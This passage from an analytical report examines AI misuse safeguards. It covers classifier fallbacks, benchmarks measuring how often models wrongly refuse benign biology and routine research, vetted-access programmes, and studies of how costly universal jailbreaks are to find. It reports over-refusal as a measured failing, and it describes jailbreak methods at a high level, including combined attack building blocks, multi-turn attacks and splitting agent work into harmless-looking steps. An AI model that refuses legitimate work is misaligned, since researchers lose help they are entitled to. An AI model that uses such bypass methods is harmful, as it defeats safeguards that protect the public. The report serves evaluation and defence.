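The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. If the flagged request is still in the conversation when the user switches back, it may trigger the switch again.

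On the API, developers have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a blocked request returns a refusal and the category of classifier that blocked it. This helps an honest developer find the problem but also gives an attacker some information about which defence to work on.

With a fallback, an attacker gets only what the weaker model will provide, and that model has its own safeguards. An innocent user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. Because a false flag does less harm, Anthropic could let Fable's classifiers fire much more often. At launch, they triggered in just under 5% of sessions, about a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier production system. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a session can include many exchanges and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, but the difference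 is still large.

Falling back to a weaker model works only while the provider has one that is both useful and safe enough. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows how safeguards change as models improve. Opus 5 answers biology questions under much the same safeguards as Opus 4.8 and is the fallback for Fable. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable's and also falls back to Opus 5.

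Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges for blocked biology requests but not for blocked cybersecurity requests, and says it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Its cyber classifiers therefore presumably have a higher false-positive rate than its biology classifiers, although Anthropic gives neither rate.

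OpenAI lets users whose prompts are blocked on GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT or Codex retry them on a less capable model.

Both companies tell the user what happened, but Anthropic did not originally plan to do so in every case. Its policy for Fable was to identify requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported on his blog that the company apologised after an outcry and switched to a visible fallback. A hidden downgrade makes it harder for an attacker to work out which requests get flagged, but it gives wrongly flagged users bad answers that they have no reason to distrust.

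### Blocking more legitimate work

OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. They could stop ten times as many attacks in the same traffic only if the earlier safeguards missed at least 90% of them. It seems more likely that most of the increase is activity that was only potentially harmful, because OpenAI also warns that the safeguards create friction for benign users. In OpenAI's offline tests, the monitor that makes the final decision performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

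OpenAI expected that Astra's safeguards would also cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. It said the checks might interrupt legitimate work, such as agents that run for a long time.

Anthropic made a more drastic choice and launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. The company believed that the model could significantly help a malicious actor, and that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The work can also be ambiguous. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

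In August Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It rewrote the rules behind the classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now trigger far fewer fallbacks. The classifier still blocks requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning they could be used for good or harm, and blocks some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. Anthropic says it verified that the new version generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report recall before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much safety was lost, if any.

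A provider can also reduce false alarms by allowing more kinds of request. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer benign requests, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. That part of the reduction did not require the classifier to get better at recognising harm.

### How often do models refuse harmless biology?

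SecureBio built a test that covers both kinds of mistake. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts that 15 experts wrote and sorted into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Examples of topics | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 249 | Obtaining live dangerous pathogens | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Dual-use | 149 | General methods of virus engineering | Verified researchers |
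| Benign | 144 | Ordinary biology, and widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

A model should refuse the first two sets of prompts when they come from a member of the public, and answer the third. The researchers sent each prompt to each model ten times. They counted a block by the provider's API as a refusal, and three smaller models judged the remaining responses by majority vote.

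Sol refused 66% of the prompts it should refuse and 1% of the benign ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the best models refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts, but it doesn't give a separate figure for dual-use prompts. Its "high-risk" figure probably combines the two sets that models should refuse, because the scores above 90% match the ones Marshall and colleagues report for the combined sets.

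The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) separates the two sets for Beam, another language model, which refused 62.9% of high-risk prompts and 67.3% of dual-use ones. The difference is small, but a model should refuse high-risk prompts more often than dual-use ones, and a combined score can hide that it doesn't.

Sol's 1% rate of mistaken refusals would also look worse in real traffic than it does in a test. If a million biology questions included 100 dangerous ones, Sol's rates would produce 66 correct refusals and about 10,000 mistaken ones. The real number of mistaken refusals would probably be lower, because SecureBio deliberately put many of its benign prompts close to the boundary with dangerous ones.

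Stricter models tend to refuse more of these borderline prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the prompts it should refuse, at 96.4%, but it also refused almost a quarter of the benign ones. However, a model can refuse more of the prompts it should with little change on benign ones. SecureBio retested Gemini 3.1 Pro after a few weeks, by which time Google had begun to block requests at the API. The model's refusals of prompts it should refuse had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on benign prompts had changed by no more than about two percentage points.

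The results also suggest that two reviewers may not make independent mistakes. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one high-risk theme, which SecureBio doesn't name for safety reasons. For each of the four strictest models, that theme accounted for more than 40% of the prompts it answered but should have refused. A provider that used one of these models to check another might gain very little on that subject.

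Other tests find much more over-refusal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 groups of three research prompts with the same framing, so that only the biological risk differed. They also included 15 prompts that any model should refuse. The *RefusalBench* leaderboard covers nine models that refused at least 95% of those 15. Among these, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of benign prompts and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 91%. The leaderboard ranks models by Youden's J, which is

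$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

Here recall is the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses. If both models refused 95% of these prompts, Grok would score 0.92 and Kimi 0.04, even though their recall would be the same.

In SecureBio's tests, however, Kimi K2.6 answered about 98% or more of the benign prompts and refused fewer than 30% of the prompts it should have refused. The two projects used different prompts and may have reached the model through different services. Since their results differ, a single benchmark is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse a particular scientist's work.

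In a test of AI agents on research tasks, the agents refused legitimate research more often overall than constructed threats. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test, BioSecBench-Refusal, which has 61 routine tasks drawn from the scientific literature and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that, when asked to do the work directly, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. They probably refused legitimate research more often because real studies name their pathogens openly, while the constructed threats were written to hide the danger.

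OpenAI's API blocked 40% of the routine research tasks given to GPT-5.5, but the same model answered about 98% or more of SecureBio's benign prompts. Safeguards that barely affect students and patients can still make a model unreliable for professional biologists.

### Access for vetted defenders and scientists

Checking who a user is gives the provider evidence that the conversation doesn't contain, and attackers should be rarer among vetted users. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run programmes that relax some safeguards for people they have vetted.

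| Programme | Who can qualify | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations that do authorised defensive work | General models with safeguards adapted to security work |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved users whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming | Models trained for cybersecurity, which refuse much less |
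| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted life-science organisations | Some dual-use biology answers |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Claude Mythos 5, without some cyber safeguards |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose | Fewer cyber restrictions on some Opus models |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Verified organisations that do life-science research | More permissive biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |

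OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out the conditions. Users have to verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept limits on what they use the models for and make legal attestations. OpenAI also monitors their use. Since September 2026 it has required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account.

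Relaxing one layer of safeguards may achieve little if another still blocks the work. OpenAI tested models on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and it completed only 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, an access tier that removes the system-level guardrails, because its training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access made a much larger difference to Astra in OpenAI's later tests of defensive work, so a defender can't tell from the tier alone how much a particular model will help.

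Anthropic separates the model from its safeguards more explicitly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model under two names. Members of Project Glasswing get Mythos with the cyber safeguards lifted. The biology programme that Anthropic planned at launch would instead lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones, so a virologist would get help with biology but not with hacking. Lifting only some safeguards limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person or someone steals an account.

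### Objections from researchers who are left out

Many legitimate users are dissatisfied. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In biology, LatchBio quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describing his daily experience of using these models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Boyle is one of the researchers behind BioSecBench-Refusal, so he isn't neutral, but the benchmark's results support his complaint.

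OpenAI replies that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and that Daybreak exists to solve this problem. This is a reasonable answer for defenders, because both individuals and organisations can apply. It is weaker for biologists, because OpenAI's biology programme and Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program admit organisations rather than individuals. An independent scientist, or one at an institution that hasn't joined, may have no way to prove that her work is legitimate.

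Anthropic told biologists that it knew the launch restrictions would frustrate them. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. This explains why Anthropic released the model to other users first, but biologists got the weaker model either way. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models for now. By then, the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models.

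A more fundamental objection is that blocking scientists protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 prompts it should have refused. Anthropic answers that Fable could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. BioTIER doesn't contradict this, because it measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful.

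But such an advantage may not last. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. If that gap holds for dangerous biology, a provider has good reason to restrict a new model at first, but much less reason to keep legitimate scientists waiting once open-weight models catch up.

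## How hard are the safeguards to get past, and how much do laboratories differ?

Turning away legitimate scientists is easier to justify if the same safeguards stop real attackers. Skilled testers have broken most of the safeguards they have studied, so they try to measure how much effort a break takes. They use the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, and the cost in dollars.

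### Hours, attempts and dollars

Expert hours are the easiest measure to understand. One of Anthropic's red-teamers took 30 hours to find the only serious vulnerability in its production system, and most amateurs would probably give up long before that. But the figure depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and it often comes from one or two successes. It also measures only how long a jailbreak takes to find. Once someone publishes it, others can start using it within minutes and continue until the provider blocks it.

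Counting vulnerabilities per thousand attempts adjusts for the amount of testing, but the result depends on what counts as an attempt. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5, a rate of 63 per thousand attacks. It tried each attack on at least 40 harmful requests, so the rate per thousand requests is below 1.6. Anthropic's rate of 0.5 per 100,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand, isn't directly comparable with either figure because it comes from human red-teamers and uses a different definition of success.

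Cost combines the success rate with the price of each attempt. A dollar figure is easy to compare with an attacker's budget, but readers may mistake it for a market price. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and assume the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools.

### The UK institute's results

The UK's AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how many hours it takes to get past them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on 1 December 2025, Xander Davies described his team's two years of work at the institute with most of the leading laboratories. The team had jailbroken every model it had tested, but some took much longer than others.

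| What Davies compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Different kinds of harmful request to one model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours, for biological misuse |
| The latest models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is roughly fortyfold, but Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". His team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes mostly reflects how quickly the team could reuse old work. Part of the increase may therefore come from the later model's resistance to known attacks. But the team's own attacks became more sophisticated over the two years, and if its members were more skilled when they attacked the later model, the comparison understates how much the safeguards improved.

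Public claims about jailbreaks conflict partly because safeguards are stronger against some kinds of request than others. A laboratory can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while someone on social media gets the same model to write something else it should refuse. Davies attributes this difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of dangerous requests.

Safeguard strength also depends on how people access the model. According to the summary published with the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

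Davies didn't name the models in these comparisons, so readers can't use his figures to rank the laboratories. The figures are also ten months old, and laboratories have since replaced their leading models.

### How FAR.AI compared four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison that names the models tested. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They divided known jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks that can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

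The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from these building blocks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, using the building blocks that tend to work. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a follow-up written in advance.

Each attack used one of the 360 harmful goals from FAR.AI's recognition test, which has 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals were technical and stated no purpose. Two outside specialists rated whether each of these was scientifically reasonable and whether it had a legitimate use.

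Running every attack with every goal on four models would have taken more than two million requests. The researchers instead tested the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried every attack on 8 goals from the domain and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They ran the attacks that were left on all 72 goals. An attack that worked on 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

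The first stage screens out few good attacks, because an attack that works 80% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 goals.

The results divide the four models into two groups. The table counts an attack once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks |
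|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | About $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | About $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI had tested about two weeks earlier, also had none, so neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's results depend on a single unusually good release.

The expert-built attacks were universal far more often than the random ones. On Grok, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Expert-built attacks were also far more likely to be universal in three or more domains, whereas most successful random attacks were universal in only one. The red-teamer didn't tailor the attacks to any model, so someone who concentrated on Gemini could probably achieve a higher success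 rate there.

The expert and random attacks mostly succeeded against the same models in the same domains. Across the ten pairings of a domain with either Grok or Gemini, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A low-effort random search may be enough for a provider to find where its defences are weak, even if it badly underestimates how often a skilled attacker will get through.

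FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds the results of the two searches and reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. "Distinct" is generous, because many of these attacks may share most of their building blocks, and a provider that fixed one weakness might stop dozens of them at once.

### Results by domain

The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Biology is also the domain where all four companies' APIs blocked most of the plain requests before the model could answer.

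A company's safeguards can improve in one domain without improving in others, as the change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 shows. In biology, 10 expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

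According to FAR.AI's full report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement overstates this result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracts harmful information from Grok in every domain.

### What does finding no jailbreak show?

Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't mean that none exist, but it does limit how common they can be among the attacks that FAR.AI could have drawn. Suppose a share $p$ of those attacks is universal. The chance that $n$ random draws contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest share that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is given by

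$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 random attacks, $p$ is about 0.3%. If universal jailbreaks were more common than that, the search would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker who draws at random therefore has to test at least 333 attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak. Multiplying this number by the cost of testing one attack gives a lower bound on the average cost of finding one.

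This is a bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try. It also applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks, and an attacker with a new technique might get through with much less effort.

Hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks for Fable or Sol could exist even though 1,000 draws found none. If all 100 million combinations were equally likely to be drawn, the 0.3% bound would allow up to 300,000 jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, since those attacks worked so well against Grok and Gemini, but they can't rule it out.

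### How large is the gap in cost?

FAR.AI's press release describes the gap between the weakest and strongest models as more than a hundredfold, but the two figures it compares were calculated differently. The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a more elaborate estimate of the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it's reliable.

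This attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on 103 requests in total, enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\big] \times m \times r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one request, $s$ is the share of candidates that pass the first test, and $m$ is the average number of candidates the attacker tries before one passes both tests. The factor $r$ raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-copies, because an attacker who needs one working idea then has fewer distinct ones to find.

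Suppose a request costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test, 1 in 20 passes both, and $r$ is 1.5. The attacker tests 20 candidates with an average of 17.5 requests each, which costs about $53 after multiplying by $r$. Without the first test, each candidate would need 103 requests, and the total would be $309.

FAR.AI calculated the cost both ways for each model and domain.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
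|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With the first test** | | | | | |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| **Without the first test** | | | | | |
| Grok 4.5 | $719 | Over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $3,300 | Over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| **Either way** | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
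| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The first test reduces the costs for Grok and Gemini by a factor of about 5 to 11, but the bound for Fable and Sol doesn't change. That bound should fall too, because an attacker who discards bad candidates after 8 requests spends much less on them than one who uses 103. The $14,200 bound therefore seems to assume that the attacker skips the first test. If so, and if nearly every candidate fails that test, FAR.AI's formula gives a bound of about $1,100 for an attacker who runs the test.

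The figures that exclude the first test put every model on the same basis. On that basis, finding a universal jailbreak for Fable or Sol costs at least 15 to 20 times as much as for Grok, and at least 2 to 7 times as much as for Gemini, outside biology. The true gaps may be much larger, because $14,200 is a lower bound. But the data support the ranking of the models more firmly than the claim of a hundredfold gap.

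The ranking of domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that cyber is Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, when total spending is divided by the number of jailbreaks found. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had universal jailbreaks. This may be because many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks resemble each other, which lowers the average cost per jailbreak but not the cost of finding a first working idea.

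These figures exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's tools. They also leave out the risk that a provider closes the attacker's account. A search like this sends thousands of harmful requests, which account monitoring is designed to detect. An attacker who has to keep buying new accounts would pay more than the table shows, especially at a provider that monitors accounts closely.

### What the automated grader missed

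FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini to grade several hundred thousand answers. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To test the grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand.

The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. The false successes hardly matter, because an attack needs 54 successes out of 72 to count as universal, and scattered errors at that rate won't produce that many.

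The misses matter much more, because if they fell evenly across all attacks, an attack that actually worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. An attack would have to work on about 98% of the goals to reach the threshold on average. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, perhaps by a lot.

The grader's miss rate was highest in biology, where it missed a third of the true jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that always worked would receive an average success rate of only 67%. The misses can't be spread completely evenly, since 10 attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the test in biology. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly for Grok 4.5 and Gemini.

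The true miss rate may also be higher than 23.6%. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, the researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader had marked as successes and failures. If most attempts in the full test failed, answers marked as failures made up a larger share of the test than of the sample, and the grader would have missed a larger share of the jailbreaks. The researchers also rechecked only the 84 answers on which the grader and the human disagreed, so the recheck could only increase agreement. It lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%.

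Grading errors are less likely to explain the results for Fable and Sol. FAR.AI's staff also read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no true jailbreaks after the recheck. By the same reasoning as before, the true share for each model is probably below 3%. If successes are that rare, the grader can have missed very few. The same check on Fable and Sol themselves would still be better.

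The grader also didn't judge whether an answer was correct. The researchers built the checklists from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, so an answer could match the checklist and still be wrong if DeepSeek had made the same mistake. If the answer was right, the attacker might have gotten much of it from DeepSeek anyway, since it is an open-weight model. The test therefore measures how well each company's safeguards hold, but it provides little evidence about how much danger a jailbroken Gemini or Grok adds.

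FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model can move to another, so the weakest safeguards largely determine how safe everyone is. This is true when the models are about equally capable. But if a weaker model can't do the dangerous work, jailbreaking it does much less to undermine a stronger model's safeguards.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI chose all its attacks in advance, while a real attacker can adjust an attack after each refusal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that methods that search for a jailbreak this way can be particularly effective against the strongest models, but they left these methods out because running them at this scale would cost too much. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be.

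Cisco's *proprietary problems* shows how much results can depend on whether a test uses single prompts or attacks that continue over several turns. Cisco tested 15 closed models both ways. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), it used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations.

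The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.2% for single prompts and 11.2% for multi-turn attacks. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast, running without its reasoning mode, had the highest multi-turn rate at 88.3%.

These four models come from the same companies as the ones FAR.AI tested, and they rank in broadly the same order in the multi-turn test, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and xAI. This makes it less likely that FAR.AI's ranking is only a result of its choice of fixed attacks. But Cisco tested earlier models and counted successful attacks rather than universal jailbreaks, so its figures don't show whether a persistent attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Fable or Sol.

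All three versions of Amazon's Nova that Cisco tested, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Multi-turn attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite, at about 8%. Having more turns can't itself put an attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker can always use the first turn to send a prompt that works alone. The two tests must therefore also have differed in other ways, such as the kinds of attack they used, so the gaps between Cisco's single-prompt and multi-turn results don't measure the effect of persistence alone.

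Cisco also found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points, to roughly 43%. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, so an attacker who chose a lower one might find them even easier to break. It screened Fable and Sol at a medium level, which should have made them easier to break, so the reasoning settings don't explain why they held up better.

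Some evidence already suggests that Sol's safeguards can be broken. МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a Russian-language article from August 2026, reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in the model. These jailbreaks reportedly let users have Sol find flaws in other people's software and exploit them autonomously. The account is second-hand and warrants caution, but it is consistent with FAR.AI's result, since specialists who can adapt their attacks may well succeed where 1,500 fixed ones fail. The institute had also broken every model it tried before then.

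Fable's safeguards had changed shortly before FAR.AI tested it. The security company F5 (2026) reports that the US government restricted access to Fable over a narrow jailbreak, and that this restriction took the model offline for everyone for 18 days. Anthropic objected that every deployed model is vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier designed to detect requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests.

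FAR.AI tested Fable in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the version with the new classifier. A count of universal jailbreaks can't be the only measure of safety, because it leaves out narrow jailbreaks that work on only a few requests. One of those could be all an attacker needs to write an exploit.

### Text answers and working agents

The models in FAR.AI's tests answered questions and had no tools. This is a reasonable test for weapons, where an attacker mainly wants information. It is less realistic for cyberattacks, because an agent can scan a network, try an exploit, read the error and try again. A jailbroken agent may therefore carry out an attack that someone with only instructions would have to carry out themselves.

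Testing without agents could make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. An agent's tool calls give the provider more to monitor, so a company that does poorly on text might still stop an attack in progress. But an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking steps, and agents running Sol rarely refused such steps in Kothamasu and colleagues' tests. This approach needs no jailbreak, so Sol's perfect score in FAR.AI's test doesn't measure how well Sol would resist it.

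### How the companies responded

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told a reporter that the results don't give a full picture of how safe Gemini is, since some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that Google uses several layers of protection and tests extensively for severe misuse.

Shah has a point about severity. FAR.AI avoided extreme worst-case requests when it wrote the technical goals, partly because safeguards may recognise them more easily. It also gave every goal equal weight, so 54 successes on the less dangerous goals would count the same as 54 on the more dangerous ones. Gemini might do better on the requests Google worries about most, and biology may be an example. But his reply doesn't explain why two competitors resisted the same attacks on the same goals.

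Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told a reporter that the findings reflect the company's sustained investment in its safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the merged company that now makes Grok, didn't respond to the reporter's request for comment.

FAR.AI gave the four companies an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct errors and fix the weaknesses. Google and SpaceXAI may therefore have blocked many of the attacks by now, and the July counts apply to the models as they were when FAR.AI tested them. FAR.AI plans to add models to its leaderboard as companies release them.

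Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, includes newer models from all four companies in a broader comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure. The tracker mostly covers other hazards, and the companies rank differently on some of them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 tries in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Google's weak result on jailbreaks in July therefore doesn't show that its models are weak against every kind of attack, and customers would need to check the specific model and danger they care about.

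## Why do similar safeguards work better at some laboratories?

Google and xAI say they protect their models with more than refusal training, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards that sound similar can perform very differently because a lot depends on how a company implements them. It has to decide which harms and products to cover and how cautious to be. It also has to keep its safeguards from all failing at once, attack its own system before launch, fix the weaknesses people report and check that they stay fixed.

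### What execution involves

A classifier protects only against the harms its developer trained it to recognise. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable's cyber classifiers cover. They should always block ransomware and sabotage of power systems, and always allow debugging and log analysis. They also block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Scams that involve no malware are outside their scope, so getting Fable to write a fake investment pitch doesn't count as bypassing them.

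A company's safeguards also have to cover every product through which people use the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports separate evaluations for the consumer app and the business API. FAR.AI tested only APIs, so its results may not hold for the companies' apps.

Laboratories also choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Fable launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

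A lower blocking threshold makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and disguising a request lowers its score by 25 points. A harmful request that would normally score 80 then scores 55, so it gets through if the threshold is 60 but is blocked if the threshold is 40. But the lower threshold also blocks every undisguised request that scores between 40 and 60, and most of those may be harmless.

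FAR.AI's test included no harmless requests, so its ranking doesn't penalize companies for blocking them. Some of the gap between the companies may therefore reflect how much legitimate work they are willing to block. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Its models rarely refused harmless questions in SecureBio's biology test, but its API often blocked routine research tasks in another test.

Adding a layer helps only if it catches what the others miss, and OpenAI's checks on cyber prompts and answers for GPT-5.6 mostly missed the same cases. OpenAI had concentrated on the classifiers around GPT-5.6, but for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals, which are a sensible place to look for a more independent layer. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often an attack that gets past Astra's refusals also gets past the classifiers. Outsiders would need that figure to judge how independent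 the two layers are.

Before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. But Xander Davies of the UK institute wrote on launch day that his team had made "substantial progress" towards one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Within a few hours of getting access, the team could extract malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, its jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task.

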